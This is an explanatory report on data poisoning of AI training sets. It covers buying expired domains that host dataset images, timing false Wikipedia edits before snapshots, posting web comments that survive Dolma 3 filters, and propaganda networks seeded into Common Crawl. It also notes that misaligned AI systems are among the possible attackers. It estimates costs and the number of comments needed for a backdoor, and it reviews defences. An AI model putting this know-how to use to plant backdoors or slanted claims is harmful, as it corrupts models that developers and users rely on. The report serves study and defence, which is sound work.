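Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets in 2022 and estimated that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. Their table, which has 2023 figures and includes newer datasets, gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, cost no more than $60 a year.

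Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired. In a set of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.3% for the English part of a LAION dataset from 2022. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had expired while its makers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

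An attacker who buys expired domains can poison a dataset only if people still download images from them. To check this, the researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The attacker in this scenario can't change the captions, which makes poisoning harder. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose only images that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains that cost $1,000 in total. The trained model then misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time.

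### Wikipedia snapshots

Developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the article stays in that copy permanently. Using 18 months of editing history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have put false edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They consider such high rates unlikely in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals.

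Wikipedia's share of the training data varies widely between models. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. An attacker who reached 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would control about 0.004% of the corpus.

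### What dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and recommended publishing each image's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the image does. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish these hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most popular download program.

The hash check discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, so a user who turns the check on loses most of the dataset. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also don't protect against images that were poisoned before the maintainer recorded the hashes.

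For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles into each snapshot in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted editors review recent changes. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

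Most training text comes from web pages, often through Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly 2 billion pages a month. Nobody has trusted originals to check these pages against. Graf and colleagues measured how much of the archive outsiders could reach through public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with their own text and ran the edited copies through Dolma 3's processing steps.

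The table applies their percentages to a crawl of 2 billion pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 68 million |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 49 million |
| Rule-based filters, such as length and repetition | 28.8% | 14 million |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 5.7 million |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 2.7 million |

About 0.13% of all pages therefore accept comments and pass the three filters. The filters removed most pages, but not because they detected the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and altered pages passed 5.5% of the time, a difference the researchers did not consider significant.

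Advertisements are not a useful way for attackers to influence training data. Third parties can place ads on millions of pages, but the text that crawlers save does not include the ads' main content.

### From reachable pages to a poison count

The 2.7 million pages are more than 10,000 times the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nobody could comment on all of them, but an attacker would need only 250 comments to remain in the corpus. A comment on a suitable page has a 3.9% chance of surviving (the product of the last four percentages), so the attacker would have to post about 6,300.

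That number is probably too low. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 short comments may have very little effect. Developers may also train on only a sample of the filtered text.

| Assumption | Comments that must reach the training set | Comments posted |
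|---|---|---|
| 250 comments are enough | 250 | 6,300 |
| The same, but the developer samples a tenth of the text | 250 | 63,000 |
| The total text must match Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 210,000 |
| The same, with sampling | 8,400 | 2.1 million |

All four rows assume that every comment gets posted, although many sites require a login or moderate their comments. They also assume that each comment survives independently of the others. Removing duplicate documents made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, presumably because each comment sat on a different page, but a filter that looked for passages repeated across pages could remove nearly all the copies at once.

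Whether poison reaches the model also depends on its type, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that produces gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one car maker is better than another.

Those claims had a weaker effect on finished models. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included such claims. In the largest model, poison making up 0.001% of the tokens (about 520,000) raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%. After further training on clean conversations, that preference was only 2.3 points higher than in an unpoisoned model. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to a different kind of poison, which survives rewriting less well.

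Developers could limit this access by removing comments before training or by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added user content with suspicion. Graf and colleagues proposed all three measures but did not test them.

### Text planted for language models

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar material. *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, reports that the network has about 150 sites, with 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

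That is 160 times the 250-document figure, but the two numbers measure different things. The Pravda articles are slanted news with no trigger, and a training corpus also contains ordinary reporting on the same events. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models but could not test this, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

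DFRLab tested Meta's model on older propaganda by giving it the start of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced one article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that archived pages are not necessarily used for training. But a model can learn from text it cannot recite, so the test doesn't show whether Meta had filtered those pages out.

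Chance also affects how much training data outsiders can reach. A Chinese network's websites used scripts to load their articles. Common Crawl doesn't run those scripts, so it archived empty pages.

Governments can also reach training data by publishing openly. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a collection of filtered Common Crawl text. They made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. One kind of publisher can therefore supply a large share of the data in a language with little text online. This is not evidence of poisoning, since state media mostly write for people.

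Some people openly try to damage models. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to link to corrupted pages for AI crawlers to collect. The campaign's existence is not evidence that it has affected any model.

### False pages that a model only retrieves

Many reported cases of "poisoned training data" probably involve no training. Chatbots often search the web while answering, so a false page can change an answer as soon as a search engine finds it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, far too soon for anyone to have trained a new model on it.

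A medical hoax probably worked the same way. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), the invented disease bixonimania first appeared in two blog posts on 15 March 2024, followed by two fake research papers. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Microsoft's Copilot, which can search the web, was referring to the disease by April.

News coverage of the Pravda network often blurs the distinction between training data and retrieved data. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. The Alliance for Securing Democracy and the Russian news outlet Meduza (2025) both present this as an effect of training data, but the NewsGuard statement that Meduza quotes refers to "retrieved data".

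A developer can stop a model from retrieving a false page by blocking the website. If the model has learned the page's content in training, blocking the site doesn't remove it, and the developer may have to retrain. An attacker can also need fewer pages to influence retrieval than training, since one well-placed page can be enough. The same page can sometimes influence a model through both training and retrieval. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles linked to Pravda sites, and Wikipedia is a source for both training and search.

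### Insiders, contractors and suppliers

All these measurements concern outsiders. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain and distribute datasets are honest, so their figures exclude attacks through a compromised supplier. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, considers attackers with more access: foreign powers that can hack a developer, company employees, and misaligned AI systems. Its comparisons are based on judgement, and it does not discuss contractors or data suppliers.

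The note proposes experiments in which the attackers can insert large amounts of data at any point in training and practise against the developer's filters. An outsider who posts web comments cannot reliably do either. The main protection it recommends is a tamper-proof record of all training data, which would make it harder for an insider or hacker to add examples secretly. The note also says that AI companies probably could not yet reliably stop someone from replacing a deployed model with an altered one, in which case an insider may not need to poison any data.

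| Attacker | Likely access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Web pages, comments, Wikipedia edits, expired domains | Measurement |
| Contractor | Examples written or labelled for fine-tuning | Judgement |
| Compromised supplier | A whole dataset, including its labels and hashes | Judgement |
| Insider or hacker | Any stage of training, and knowledge of the filters | Judgement |

Contractors may have more influence than their small output suggests. A contractor who wrote 1% of a 10,000-example fine-tuning dataset would have written 100 examples, about five times the 19 that Souly and colleagues' formula gives for a 50% success rate. But developers can check 10,000 examples far more carefully than billions of web pages, and they know who wrote them. Nobody seems to have measured which of these matters more.

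### What a search for attacks can show

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they checked every domain with more than ten images and found one suspicious case, which turned out to be a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 4.2 million domains hosted at least one image that had changed. They inspected a few thousand of these and found nothing malicious.

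This is good evidence that attacks of this kind were not common, but it can't rule out thousands of them. If 3,000 of the inspected domains had been chosen at random, finding no attack would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one domain in 1,000 being malicious, or about 4,200 domains. The search also covered only one route into the data.

The Pravda pages in Common Crawl show that planted text was available to developers, but not that any of them trained on it or that it changed a model's answers. Showing both would require the developer's training data and a comparison with a model trained without the text. Outsiders rarely have either for a commercial model, so even a successful attack could go unrecorded.
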